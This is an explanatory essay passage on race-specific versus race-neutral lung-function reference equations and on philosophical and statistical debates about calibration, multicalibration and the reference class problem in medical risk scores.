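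In 2002, Ari Lahti and colleagues proposed that laboratories directly check what share of each group falls beyond each limit of the common range. A standard laboratory range leaves out 2.5% of healthy people at each end. They recommended separate ranges if more than 4.1% or less than 0.9% of either group falls beyond either limit, and a single range if all four shares are between 1.8% and 3.2%. For results in between, the laboratory has to decide on other grounds, such as whether separate ranges would be useful to doctors. The minority in the example would get its own range.

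Under both rules, Black and white groups of equal size should have separate norms for lung function. Their average scores differ by about 0.8 standard deviations. If a common lower limit were set so that 2.5% of all healthy people fell below it, about 4.4% of the Black group and 0.6% of the white group would fall below it.

However, neither rule accounts for why the groups differ. Smokers have lower lung function than non-smokers, so if the difference were large enough, the same calculations would give smokers their own norm, and much of the damage from smoking would count as normal. That would be unacceptable because smoking is known to damage the lungs. Kingma made the same point about heavy drinkers and their livers. Whether Black patients should have a separate norm depends on whether their lower average lung function is more like women's or more like smokers'.

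### False alarms or hidden damage

The best argument for group norms is an analogy with sex. Healthy women have smaller lungs than healthy men of the same height, and every widely used equation allows for this. If healthy people in different racial groups also differ for reasons that have nothing to do with harm, a common norm will be wrong in the same way as a norm that ignored sex. In the group with smaller lungs, many healthy people will have unnecessary scans, lose jobs that require normal lungs or miss out on operations. In the group with larger lungs, a patient can lose a good deal of lung function before anyone notices.

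The argument for a common norm is that many of the known influences on lung growth are harmful and unequally distributed. Optum Health Education lists premature birth, infections, poor nutrition, second-hand smoke and air pollution among them. If a group's average is low because more of its children breathed dirty air, a norm built from that group makes the damage look normal, just as a local growth chart can hide stunting. The American Thoracic Society, the main US professional body for lung specialists, argues that race-specific equations distract doctors from causes of poor lung function they could address, and may delay diagnosis.

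*Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* points out that race is also an inaccurate proxy for such causes. A Black patient who grew up in a rich suburb with clean air is judged against the same lowered norm as one who grew up beside a motorway.

Applied consistently, the argument from deprivation requires a different norm from GLI-Global. GLI-Global averages four groups, so it includes whatever harm those groups have suffered, and it also lowers the expected value for white patients. A norm that treated no deprivation as normal would have to come from people who grew up in good conditions or, failing that, from the group with the best results. Few doctors want such a norm. In *Current Practices and Preferences Regarding Race and Spirometry Interpretation*, Brems, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2026) asked American lung specialists to rate the alternatives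 to race-specific equations from 1 to 5. The median rating was 4 for a race-neutral GLI equation and 2 for using the white equation for everyone.

Researchers have not established how much each cause contributes. One old explanation was that Black people have shorter trunks, and so smaller chests, for their standing height. *A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements* reports that, in data from 6,984 Americans, adding sitting height made the predictions slightly more precise but did not explain the differences between groups. Boas and colleagues note that genetic ancestry contributes to differences in lung function between populations, but that race is no substitute for ancestry and environmental exposures also matter.

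Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues (2025) report in *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* that an influential 1974 study of asbestos workers suggested social and economic factors might be unimportant because the racial difference appeared so consistently. This reasoning is weak, since Black Americans' social disadvantage was just as consistent.

More data from healthy volunteers will not settle the matter, because the researchers' filter for "healthy" is imperfect. It removes smokers and people with symptoms, but it cannot remove people whose lungs grew poorly in childhood and who feel well. The gap between two groups of apparently healthy people therefore has several parts:

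observed gap = gap that would exist in equally good conditions + harm without symptoms + undetected disease

Suppose the observed gap is 0.4 litres. The whole gap might have remained even if both groups had grown up in the same good conditions. Or their lungs might then have been identical, and pollution has lowered the measurement of everyone in one group by 0.4 litres without causing symptoms. Both possibilities produce the same data. In both, a race-specific equation fits the volunteers better than a common one, and a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the total gap.

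The screening for healthy people has sometimes been much worse. Until recently, Grady Memorial Hospital in Atlanta judged men's lung volumes by a 1964 norm based on supposedly healthy men, many of whom smoked, according to Russell, Han and colleagues (2026) in *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation*.

To separate the parts of the gap, researchers need information from outside the reference sample, such as people's childhood exposures or the later outcomes of patients whose results are normal by one equation and abnormal by the other.

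### Millions of changed results

In 2024 a team led from Harvard Medical School projected the effects of a complete US switch from GLI-2012 to GLI-Global. They used data on 369,077 people from two rounds of a national health survey, a study of heart disease in several ethnic groups, UK Biobank and the American transplant register. The projections cover 249 million Americans aged 6 to 79.

The classification of breathing impairment might change for about 12.5 million people. The largest changes were in nonobstructive impairment, in which the lungs hold or expel too little air although the airways are not unusually narrow. This finding became 141% more common among Black people, 69% less common among white people and 77% less common among Hispanic people. Because white people are the largest group, the total number of Americans with this finding fell by 4.7 million.

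The table shows the net changes for Black and white Americans. COPD (chronic obstructive pulmonary disease) is a lasting narrowing of the airways, often caused by smoking. The rows on firefighting and impairment ratings include only adults exposed to dust or fumes at work.

| | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Nonobstructive impairment | +2.34 million | −5.37 million |
| Moderate to severe COPD | +428,000 | −1.10 million |
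| Lungs too weak for firefighting | +754,000 | −1.27 million |
| Moderate to severe medical impairment rating | +638,000 | −938,000 |
| Yearly disability pay for veterans | +$1.10 billion | −$0.52 billion |

The figure for firefighting includes many people who would never apply for the job. Annual disability pay would rise for about 216,000 Black veterans, most of them by $1,991 or $4,110 and 2.9% of them by $27,600. It would fall by either $1,991 or $4,110 for about 150,000 white veterans.

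The team also recalculated the order of the 1,399 people on the lung transplant waiting list at the start of 2020. Nearly 89% would have changed position, many only because others moved past them. Black and Asian candidates would have moved up by 21 places on average and waited about four days less, while white and Hispanic candidates would have moved down by four places and waited about a day longer. One 72-year-old Black woman would have moved up 150 places. The score used to set priority since 2023 no longer includes spirometry, so this part of the analysis applies only to the earlier system.

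The ratio of FEV₁ to FVC, which doctors use to diagnose obstruction (narrowed airways), changes much less because a lower expectation for both volumes largely cancels out in the ratio. Moffett and colleagues found no significant change in the share of patients with obstruction, but restriction (small lungs) rose from 26.8% to 37.5% among Black patients and fell from 22.6% to 18.0% among white patients.

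The choice of equation can reverse a comparison between groups. Slides published by New York City describe a 2022 study in which Black participants had better lung function than white participants according to race-specific equations, but worse according to a universal one. An auditor comparing the groups' scores would need to know which equation produced them before deciding which group was worse off.

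A lower score can help or harm the same patient, depending on the decision. In 2023 Bonner and colleagues gave thoracic surgeons a description of a Black patient with lung cancer and randomly varied the equation used to calculate the lung function results. About 79% recommended removing a lobe of the lung when the results came from the equation for Black patients, compared with 53% when they came from a race-neutral equation. Surgery can cure the cancer, but patients with weak lungs are more likely to have complications. The experiment cannot show which group of surgeons made the better decision.

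### Equal accuracy with different diagnoses

The Harvard-led team then tested how well each set of equations predicted illness, and found almost no difference. They used the C statistic, which for yes-or-no outcomes equals the area under the curve. Here it is the probability that a random person with the outcome has a lower lung function score than a random person without it. For ten-year mortality, the statistic was 0.620 with both sets. Across eleven outcomes, the difference ranged from −0.008, for death within 45 days on the transplant list, to +0.011, for a hospital stay in the past year.

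This is compatible with 12.5 million changed results because the C statistic depends only on the order of people's scores. GLI-Global lowers the scores of any two Black patients by similar amounts, so their order rarely changes. The order of two white patients also rarely changes. Two patients are likely to switch order only if they come from different groups and their scores were already close. Some of these switches put the sicker person lower and others put the healthier person lower, so their effects on the C statistic partly cancel out.

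A small drop in scores can push everyone just above a threshold below it at once. When Black patients' scores fall by 0.43, results between the threshold of −1.645 and about −1.2 become abnormal. In a healthy population whose scores follow a standard bell curve, that is 6% of people, more than the 5% who were already below the threshold.

The figures for new cases of asthma and COPD came from UK Biobank, whose participants are 95% white. In about 90% of random pairs from such a sample, both people are white, so the two sets of equations could hardly have performed differently there.

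The equations did differ when compared at the lower limit of normal instead of across the whole range. For most outcomes, GLI-Global flagged more of the Black participants who had the outcome, but also more of those who did not. Among white and Hispanic participants, it flagged fewer of both. The C statistic shows that the equations rank people about equally well, but it can't be used to decide where abnormality should begin for each group.

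### Are the reclassified patients ill?

Vyas, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tried to find out in *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients*, which followed 24,662 people who had spirometry at least twice at Massachusetts General Hospital between 1997 and 2020. Switching from race-specific coefficients to GLI-Global reclassified 19% of the 988 Black patients from normal to abnormal on FEV₁ or FVC, and 15% of the 22,297 white patients from abnormal to normal. If GLI-Global is right about the reclassified patients, lung function should decline in the Black patients as it does in people with lung disease, and in the white patients as it does in healthy people. The table shows the average yearly change in FEV₁.

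| Result on FEV₁ | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
| Normal by both equations | −1.59% | −1.97% |
| Different by the two equations | −2.06% | −1.82% |
| Abnormal by both equations | −1.89% | −2.45% |

The differences follow the pattern that supporters of GLI-Global would hope for, and Vyas and colleagues conclude that the new categories appear accurate, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Only 110 Black patients changed category on FEV₁, and the 95% confidence interval for their yearly decline ran from 0.64% to 3.47%, a range that includes all the other figures in the table.

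The results for FVC do not fit the pattern. Black patients who changed category on FVC declined at about the same rate as those normal by both equations (1.08% and 1.16% a year). Among white patients, those abnormal by both equations declined most slowly. Vyas and colleagues suggest that the sickest patients may have died and dropped out of the data, which would make the rest look stable. Their summary presents the faster decline of reclassified Black patients as established, but they also call their findings preliminary, which is a better description.

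Critics of GLI-Global have reported high error rates. Zavorsky and colleagues analysed results from 9,147 patients at a Californian hospital and reported that when race-neutral equations identified obstruction in Black patients, 45% of the findings were false, and that the equations missed 27% of true cases. However, their benchmark for a true case was the result of a race-specific equation, so any disagreement counted as an error by the race-neutral equation, whether or not the patient was ill. If they had used GLI-Global as the benchmark, the same disagreements would have counted as errors by the race-specific equation.

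Zavorsky and colleagues also built their own equations from 3,771 patients with normal results, and these fitted better when they included race. This is solid evidence that the groups differ, which nobody disputes, but the fit would improve in the same way if the whole difference came from deprivation. The improvement was modest. Race accounted for at most 4% of the variation, and including it reduced the typical error for FEV₁ and FVC in Black and white patients from 0.36 to 0.33 litres. The difference was not significant in one of their two statistical tests, and they acknowledge that it may not matter in practice.

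Studies that use independent outcomes are more informative. In *Author Reply*, Cooper and Stanojevic (2026) cite nine publications in which race-neutral results corresponded more closely than race-specific ones to symptoms, COPD flare-ups, abnormal scans or deaths. The much larger Harvard-led analysis found the two approaches about equal. This evidence gives little support to the claim that race-specific equations predict illness better, but it does not establish that GLI-Global sets the right threshold for any group.

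### Guidance and practice

An American Thoracic Society panel met in 2021 and failed to agree, according to UCSF Health, then continued to discuss new evidence for nearly two years. In 2023 the society recommended GLI-Global for everyone, and the European Respiratory Society endorsed the recommendation. The American society placed the "burden of proof of benefit" on anyone who wants to keep using race. But its announcement left open what the ideal reference population is, and called for equations built from data without racial labels.

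Practice is changing unevenly. In the survey by Brems and colleagues, 54% of respondents said their laboratory used a race-neutral equation, and 9% wanted to keep using only race-specific equations. The survey took place in early 2024, though its results came out in February 2026, and nearly all of its 66 respondents worked in academic hospitals. Before pausing the transition, the Department of Veterans Affairs had reported that about 30% of its laboratories had switched. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) describes a similar trend in other parts of medicine, with a growing number of specialties and institutions abandoning race-based tools.

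American regulations conflict over race-based lung equations. Since May 2025, federal rules have required hospitals and doctors to make reasonable efforts to find and reduce discrimination by the tools they use in patient care. In July 2025, Khazanchi and colleagues argued that a hospital using race-based lung equations may be breaking these rules, though they were unsure how the government would enforce them. At that time, regulations on workplace safety and veterans' benefits still required the equations in some programmes. The American Medical Association's guide to rating impairment, which most states consult when they compensate injured workers, also recommended them. Its editors had accepted a change a year earlier but had not yet published it.

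Compensation has been contentious for decades. In the 1990s the manufacturer Owens Corning argued that Black workers in Baltimore could not join a lawsuit over asbestos because their lung function was not low enough by the standard for Black people. A judge rejected the argument in 1999.

The switch has also exposed a gap in the norms: GLI's norm for total lung capacity comes only from white people. Doctors measure total lung capacity to confirm restriction, since spirometry cannot measure the air left in the lungs after a full breath out. The society's recommendations, as summarised in slides for the National Academies, include no racial adjustment for this test either. Russell and colleagues compared GLI's norm with the old ones in 7,877 patients at Grady Memorial Hospital, 89% of whom were Black. The share of Black patients with abnormally low capacity was 6.7% under the old norms and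 40.8% under GLI's.

Part of this large jump came from the old norms, which included the 1964 one and a 12% reduction for Black patients. The rest came from applying one group's norm to everybody. A hospital that follows current guidance therefore judges a Black patient's spirometry against an average of four groups, and her lung capacity against a norm drawn from white people. Russell and colleagues caution that finding more abnormal results does not necessarily mean detecting disease better.

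In their reply to a critic of race-neutral equations, Cooper and Stanojevic concede that all existing equations rely on an outdated concept of health that ignores many factors affecting the lungs over a lifetime.

### Thresholds tied to outcomes

A doctor could also judge a result by what it predicts instead of how unusual it is. Doctors already treat high blood pressure because it raises the risk of strokes and heart attacks, even in countries where most old people have it. Lung specialists have a simple threshold of this kind for COPD, an FEV₁/FVC ratio below 0.70 for everyone. Some evidence suggests that it predicts hospital stays and deaths from COPD better than the lower limit of normal does. But the ratio falls with age even in healthy people, so a fixed threshold flags many healthy old people and can miss disease in the young.

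Another candidate is the FEV₁ quotient, which ignores age, height and race. It divides a patient's FEV₁ by 0.5 litres for a man or 0.4 litres for a woman. A woman with an FEV₁ of 2.0 litres has a quotient of 5, whatever her racial group. The quotient suits prognosis because low lung function carries a similar risk of death in different racial groups, according to earlier research cited by Vyas and colleagues.

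The quotient is much less suitable for diagnosis. A small, healthy woman of 85 might have an FEV₁ of 1.4 litres and a quotient of 3.5. A tall man of 40 with the same quotient would have an FEV₁ of 1.75 litres and would almost certainly be seriously ill. To tell these cases apart, a doctor has to know what is usual for people of their age and size, which again requires a norm population. Brems and colleagues' respondents gave methods of this kind a median rating of 3 out of 5.

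The quotient also has its own reference population. Its divisors, 0.5 litres for men and 0.4 litres for women, are roughly the 1st percentiles of FEV₁ in particular groups of patients with lung disease.

Researchers can tie a threshold to an outcome and still set it separately for each group, as they have with body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. The usual threshold for obesity is a BMI of 30. In 2021 Caleyachetty and colleagues used the records of nearly 1.5 million people in England to find the BMI at which other ethnic groups developed type 2 diabetes as often as white people with a BMI of 30, after adjusting for age and sex.

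| Group | BMI with the same risk of diabetes |
|---|---|
| White | 30.0 |
| Black | 28.1 |
| Chinese | 26.9 |
| Arab | 26.6 |
| South Asian | 23.9 |

In symbols, they chose a threshold t for each group g so that:

risk of diabetes (BMI = t, group = g) = risk of diabetes (BMI = 30, white)

These thresholds have the opposite effect to race-specific lung norms. If deprivation raises a group's risk of diabetes, the group gets a lower threshold and its members qualify for help sooner, whereas if deprivation lowers a group's lung function, a group-specific norm lowers the standard and its members qualify later. Group-specific thresholds can therefore reveal disadvantage when they are set at the same level of risk for every group, or hide it when they are set at the same percentile within each group.

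But thresholds tied to outcomes still depend on a reference population. The right-hand side of the equation is the risk for white people in England at a BMI that doctors had already chosen. The left-hand side uses the risks for ethnic minorities in England, which may not apply to people in India or China. In 2004, the World Health Organization found that the BMI at which health risks began to rise varied from 22 to 25 across Asian populations, and it declined to set a single new cut-off for all Asians. England's guideline body, NICE, uses 27.5 for several Asian, Middle Eastern and Black groups together, which is well above the table's figure for South Asians and slightly below its figure for Black people.

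A BMI threshold depends on the outcome used to set it as much as on the population. In a 2011 analysis of more than a million people in Asia, Indians and Bangladeshis with a high BMI did not have a higher risk of death. A threshold based on those data would be very different from one based on English data on diabetes.

Lung function would raise the same choices. Suppose a health service decides to offer closer monitoring to anyone with a 20% risk of dying within ten years (the figures are invented). People of a certain age might reach that risk at an FEV₁ of 1.8 litres in a prosperous city, but at 2.1 litres in a mining region with dirty air and few doctors. A single threshold from the pooled data would fall between the two, depending on how many people came from each place. If the health service set separate thresholds instead, it would have to decide which differences between people justify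 them, such as region, race, income or occupation.

Assessors deciding on disability pay need to know whether a person can do a job, and spirometry is a poor guide to that. Khazanchi and colleagues describe early studies in which the exercise capacity doctors estimated from FEV₁ differed from the measured capacity by as much as 150%. Assessors could sometimes measure a worker's capacity directly with an exercise test, which doesn't require an estimate of what is normal for Black or white people. They would still have to decide how much exercise capacity the job requires.

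## What does fairness between groups say about an individual patient?

A patient with a risk score of 80% wants to know how likely she is to fall ill, but a fairness audit evaluates a model on groups of patients. Many philosophers and computer scientists think calibration within groups, one of the criteria in the earlier fracture example, also protects individuals because it makes a score mean the same thing whoever receives it.

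Let s be the score that a model gives a patient, between 0 and 1, and let Y be 1 if she goes on to have the outcome and 0 if she does not. The model is calibrated overall if, for every score r:

P(Y = 1 | s = r) = r

It is calibrated within groups if the same is true inside every group d that the auditor has chosen:

P(Y = 1 | s = r, group = d) = r

If the groups are women and men, the test requires that 30% of the women with a score of 0.3 have the outcome, and 30% of the men with that score. A weaker version drops the final "= r" and requires only that the two frequencies match. If 40% of both women and men with a score of 0.3 had the outcome, the model would pass the weaker test at that score but fail the stronger one.

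A model can be calibrated overall but not within groups. Suppose equal numbers of women and men have a score of 0.3, and 20% of these women and 40% of these men fall ill. Overall, 30% fall ill, as the score predicts. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) measures miscalibration as the difference between the two rates, here 20 percentage points. It argues that decisions based on such scores are systematically less justified for one group than for the other.

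### The case for calibration

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) tests eleven proposed fairness criteria against an example in which the predictions are clearly fair. Each person receives a coin labelled with its true probability of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. A model uses the labelled probability as the person's score and predicts heads if the score is above 50%.

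| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 at 75%, 8 at 12.5% | 10 at 60%, 10 at 40% |
| People whose coin lands heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Of these, predicted heads | 9 | 6 |
| People whose coin lands tails | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| Of these, predicted heads | 3 | 4 |

The model does not use the rooms to make predictions, and no other model could be expected to predict better, yet its sensitivity is 90% in room A and 60% in room B. It fails ten of the eleven criteria, even though heads are equally common in both rooms. It meets only calibration within groups, because every score is the coin's true probability. Hedden concludes that none of the ten failed criteria is necessary for fairness.

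Hedden gives a separate argument for calibration, since surviving one example is not a reason to want it. If scores were miscalibrated, the same score would be evidence of different probabilities for people in different groups. Taking the score at face value would then seem to amount to "treating individuals differently in virtue of their differing group membership".

Hedden says that calibration is perhaps necessary for fairness and probably not sufficient. He is judging predictions, not the decisions people base on them. He also points out that calibration can require a model to use group membership. If the coins had no labels, but everyone in room A had a 10% coin and everyone in room B a 30% coin, only a model that used the room could be calibrated in both.

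Other philosophers doubt that miscalibration is always unfair. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, argue that it implies unfairness in some cases but not in others, depending on how the scores affect people's welfare. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues that people do not think miscalibration entails unfair bias in ordinary settings such as hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different.

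### What does Emily's score mean?

Hu makes a different objection. She argues that calibrating a model within groups does not give an individual's score a fixed meaning, because every person belongs to many groups. In her example, everyone has a score of 8, which means an 80% probability of the outcome. The table shows how many people in each group actually have the outcome. All eight groups of men and women are the same size.

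| | Men | Women | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 35 | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Black, aged 20 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 35 | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| White, aged 20 | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Everyone | 92.5% | 67.5% | 80% |

The model is calibrated by race, by age, and by race and age together, but not by sex. Emily is a white woman of 20. Her probability is 80% if she is classed only as white or only as a 20-year-old, and 67.5% if she is classed only as a woman. It is 65% if she is classed as a white woman or as a 20-year-old woman, and 70% if she is classed by all three characteristics. Adding characteristics can therefore lower the estimate from 80% to 65% and then raise it to 70%, so there is no reason to think it would stay at 70% if the table included another characteristic.

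Calibration by race settles what Emily's score means only if race is the right reference class for her. If it is, learning her sex, or that she has a disability, should not change a doctor's estimate. The same would have to be true of every other patient, but the characteristics that matter probably vary from one patient to another.

Hu argues that saying scores mean the same thing "on average" does not help, because one still has to choose which group to average over. A general method for finding the right class would not help either. Anyone who had one could look up the frequency in each patient's class directly and would not need the assurance that calibration offers.

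Hu suspects that philosophers overlooked the problem because their examples are so simple. The people in Hedden's rooms differ only in their coins and their room, so the question of which other group to use never comes up.

### Why only a perfect predictor passes every test

Calibration within *every* group would remove the ambiguity, but Hu points out that only a perfect predictor can achieve it, one that gives 100% to everyone who will fall ill and 0% to everyone else. If 100 patients have a score of 80% and 80 of them fall ill, the 20 who stay well are also a group, and in that group the score is 80% but the frequency of illness is zero. An auditor can construct a group like this whenever a model gives scores between 0% and 100%.

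That standard may be too strict, since nobody could have picked out the 20 healthy patients beforehand. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) uses an example about rain forecasts to argue that it is unreasonable to expect accuracy in a group that can be identified only after the event.

If the auditor may use only characteristics known in advance, the best possible model gives each person the true frequency of the outcome among everyone with the same recorded characteristics. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) shows that this model, the Bayes optimal predictor, is the only one calibrated at the level of individuals. If a hospital recorded only race, age and sex, the model would give every woman of Emily's race and age a 70% chance of the outcome, including the 30%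 who would not have it.

So a model can be calibrated without predicting perfectly, even in every group that a hospital can recognise. But a weaker form of Hu's objection still holds. A hospital that also recorded smoking would have a different optimal model, which might give Emily a different number, and neither hospital has enough patients to find its optimal model.

### Can calibration be about groups instead?

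A defender of calibration could concede that it does not determine what Emily's own score means, and claim only that women's scores as a group mean the same as men's. Hu replies that a model scores individual women, never women as a group, and that the "average woman" is not an actual person. The weaker claim is also much less reassuring, because Emily learns only that white people and Black people with her score have the outcome equally often on average, which does not help her decide about treatment.

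This is a fair complaint from a patient, but a regulator is concerned with the group as a whole. If only 67.5% of women with a score of 80% fall ill, the model overstates risk across thousands of women, whatever the right figure is for any one of them. Hu accepts that calibration might matter for reasons other than the meaning of individual scores, and that her argument may not persuade people who use calibration as a diagnostic tool.

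Hedden takes a middle position between fairness to individuals and fairness to groups, asking whether a model is unfair to individuals *because* they belong to some group. Hu answers that a doctor who acts on Emily's score alone does not treat her as a woman any more than as a white person or a 20-year-old. Miscalibration by sex shows that women's scores are too high on average, but not that Emily's is too high because she is a woman.

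Establishing that requires knowing why the model made the error. For example, its training data might have included few women, in whom the disease develops differently. Hedden suggests understanding "because of" in terms of causes or explanations, so he needs the same kind of information. Miscalibration is therefore a good reason to look for an unfair cause, but it does not prove that one exists.

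Someone also has to decide which groups count. The philosopher Benjamin Eva, whom Hu discusses, would require fairness only between socially significant groups, such as young and old. In his example, a model gives every driver with good credit a 5% risk of an accident and every driver with bad credit a 10% risk. Young drivers' actual risk is 3.75% whatever their credit, while old drivers' is 2.5% with good credit and 5% with bad. Young and old drivers have the same average score and the same average risk, so Eva considers the model fair to both. Hu thinks this is little consolation to an old driver with good credit, who gets the same score as a riskier young driver.

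In *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, Höltgen (2026) rejects an assumption that Hu's objection relies on, though he does not reply to her directly. He argues that the reference class problem is "not actually a problem", because no event has a single true probability and every probability comes from a method of prediction. Different methods are calibrated on different sets of cases, so one should choose a method calibrated on the sets one cares about.

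Höltgen's definition of calibration is broader than the usual one. Predictions are calibrated on a set of cases if they add up to the number of events that occur:

Σ pᵢ = Σ yᵢ

If a thousand patients' predicted readmission risks add up to 200, and 200 patients return, the predictions are calibrated on that set. The hospital can then plan its beds and budget without knowing which patients will come back. Höltgen proves that if a person's predictions are calibrated on every set of cases with equal stakes, they can correctly forecast the total benefit of a policy, and can therefore choose the policy that does the most good overall.

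A patient is in a different position, because she may face the decision only once. Höltgen concedes that we can't expect calibration across a few high-stakes decisions, such as choosing a treatment for breast cancer, although a method's good record gives some reason to trust it. The actress Angelina Jolie's doctors estimated her risk of breast cancer at 87%, presumably from data on women with the same genetic mutation. Höltgen thinks she was right to call this her own risk, provided she understood that it depended on the doctors' model. Hu and Höltgen therefore agree that no single number is correct for Emily independently of the method used, and disagree mainly about whether anyone should have expected one.

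### Correcting many groups at once

Multicalibration aims to improve on calibration by race or sex alone. A model is multicalibrated if it is approximately calibrated in every group in a large collection, where groups may overlap. The collection might contain every group an auditor can define with up to four characteristics, such as women over 70 who smoke and have diabetes. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) treats the choice of grouping as the reference class problem, with finer groupings giving stronger forms of calibration.

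Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced multicalibration because a model can be calibrated in a few large groups and still be wrong about many of the patients in them. Suppose that 20% of the patients in a group have a 42% risk of a disease and the rest have a 2% risk. A model that gives everyone the group's average, 10%, is calibrated in the group but underestimates the risk of the patients who most need help. If the auditor's collection of groups includes one that picks out those patients, multicalibration requires the model to give them a higher score.

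The method for making a model multicalibrated is simple:

1. Search the collection for a group, or for the people in a group who share a score, whose average score differs from the frequency of the outcome by more than a chosen tolerance.
2. Shift those people's scores by the difference.
3. Repeat until no such group remains.

In Hu's example, the first correction would lower the women's scores from 80% to 67.5% and raise the men's to 92.5%. The scores would then be slightly miscalibrated by race. Among women with the new score of 67.5%, 70% of Black women and 65% of white women have the outcome. If the tolerance is 5 points, these gaps are acceptable and the process stops. If the collection also includes the eight groups defined by race, age and sex together, six of them still need correcting. Emily's group does not, because 67.5% is close enough to 70%.

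The process has to end because every correction makes the model more accurate. Shifting a group's scores by its gap g reduces the average squared error by g²μ, where μ is the group's share of all patients. The correction by sex reduces the error from 0.160 to 0.144. If the method corrects only gaps of more than 5 points in groups containing at least 5% of patients, each correction reduces the error by at least 0.000125. The error starts at 0.160 and cannot fall below zero, so there can be at most 1,280 corrections.

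Multicalibration therefore does not reduce accuracy, unlike fairness criteria that require equal error rates. But it protects only the groups in the collection, and only if the data record the outcome correctly. A multicalibrated version of the American algorithm that predicted patients' costs would have predicted costs accurately for many more groups, but would still have underestimated how ill Black patients were.

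Hu accepts that multicalibration can improve predictions but denies that it ensures scores mean the same thing. Each added group covers one more possible reference class, and an imperfect model always remains miscalibrated for some group that was not included.

### When two models disagree about a patient

Two multicalibrated models can still give the same patient very different risks. Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show that such disagreement cannot persist across a large share of patients, because it can be used to improve at least one of the models.

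Suppose a hospital has 10,000 patients and two models that predict readmission, and the predictions differ by more than 10 percentage points for 1,600 patients. The first model predicts the higher risk for 1,000 of them, and the second does for the other 600. The hospital takes the larger group as a new reference class. In this group, the first model's average prediction is 30% and the second's is 15%. The two averages can't both be right, and if 18% of the group returned, the first model's average is 12 points too high. The hospital lowers the first model's predictions for all 1,000 patients by 12 points, which makes that model more accurate, and then compares the two models again.

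The hospital repeats this until the models rarely disagree. Each correction shrinks the errors, so the process must end, as with multicalibration. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) describes a later extension that also makes the models agree on the best action for each patient.

In their 2025 article, Roth and Tolbert use this result to separate two versions of the reference class problem. Venn's version concerns a single person and can't be solved with finite data. The other arises when two models are consistent with every group that anyone has checked but often disagree about individuals. Roth and Tolbert argue that making thousands of predictions reduces the arbitrariness of each, because when two models disagree about many people, those people form a reference class large enough to test.

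They estimate that getting two fairly good models to agree within 5 points on 95% of patients would take about 800 rounds and data from about 34,000 patients, however many characteristics the hospital records. These figures leave out constant factors, so they are only a rough guide. The number of patients needed rises steeply with precision. By the same formula, agreement within 1 point on 99% of patients would take data from about 9.5 million patients.

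The result depends on several assumptions:

- The parties must accept the same data, or at least agree on how to sample patients and record outcomes. The three heart-risk scores that gave conflicting advice about aspirin came from different datasets, so reconciling them would require a common population. Chang and colleagues propose using the method to settle similar disagreements about which patients benefit from a treatment.
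- The corrected model may take a different form from the original. A hospital that insists on a short scoring sheet may have to live with equally accurate sheets that disagree.
- The guarantee covers a share of all patients in the population sampled. If the models may still disagree about 5% of patients, and a minority group makes up 3%, they could disagree about every member of that minority.

Roth and colleagues say that they guarantee agreement, not truth. In their example, one forecaster believes that every day has a 50% chance of rain. Another believes that before time began, God randomly chose half of the days to be rainy. The same weather records fit both beliefs.

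The process can also stop too early. Two models of Emily's risk that use only race and age could both give everyone in Hu's table 80%. There would be no disagreement to correct, even though women have the outcome 67.5% of the time and men 92.5%. The error would show up only if someone produced a third model that accounts for sex.

The two sides also differ here. Roth and colleagues show that a hospital never has to choose arbitrarily between equally good models that disagree about many patients. Hu asks whether a doctor who sees the same score for Emily and another patient should believe the same thing about both. Reconciling two models makes their scores more accurate, but Emily's case shows that it does not prove they have agreed on the right class.

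It does let people challenge a prediction, but only if they have data and can build a competing model. A patients' organisation could use it to contest a hospital's model on behalf of women, but a patient with a rare combination of conditions could not.

Roth and colleagues consider what to tell Kasey, one of the few people for whom the models' predictions still differ. Because such cases are uncommon, an institution can send them to a panel of experts or act on the prediction more favourable to the person. The second option works if a high score brings a free nurse visit. It is less clearly suited to surgery, where acting on a score that is too high or too low can harm the patient.

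### When the groups are small

Both methods need groups that are large enough to measure. Suppose that the true risk among women like Emily is 70% and that the hospital has records of 25 of them. The standard error of the observed frequency is:

√(0.7 × 0.3 / 25) ≈ 0.09

That is about 9 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 52% to 88%, which includes every probability given for Emily in Hu's example. The hospital would need about 84 such women to distinguish 70% from 80% with a margin of 10 points, and more than 1,300 to distinguish 70% from 67.5%. It could add records from other hospitals, but those women might differ from its own patients in ways that affect their risk.

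Chance differences between small groups can also prompt needless corrections. Suppose a model correctly gives a 70% risk to every patient in 100 separate subgroups of 25. The observed rate of the outcome will still be at least 10 percentage points from 70% in about 38 of those subgroups. A hospital that adjusted the scores to match the observed rates would make its model worse.

For this reason, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues guarantee calibration only in groups above a minimum size. The amount of data required depends much more on the size of the smallest group than on the number of groups. In their simplest calculation, going from a thousand groups to a million only doubles the data required, while halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by 64. They go on to reduce the requirement, but rare groups still add the most to it.

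This limit most harms patients who belong to several minorities at once. According to work Hu cites on intersectionality, the study of how disadvantages combine, the "average" member of a group usually resembles its more advantaged members. An average for women may describe elderly immigrant women with disabilities poorly, and the data may include too few of them to check.

### Letting the data define the groups

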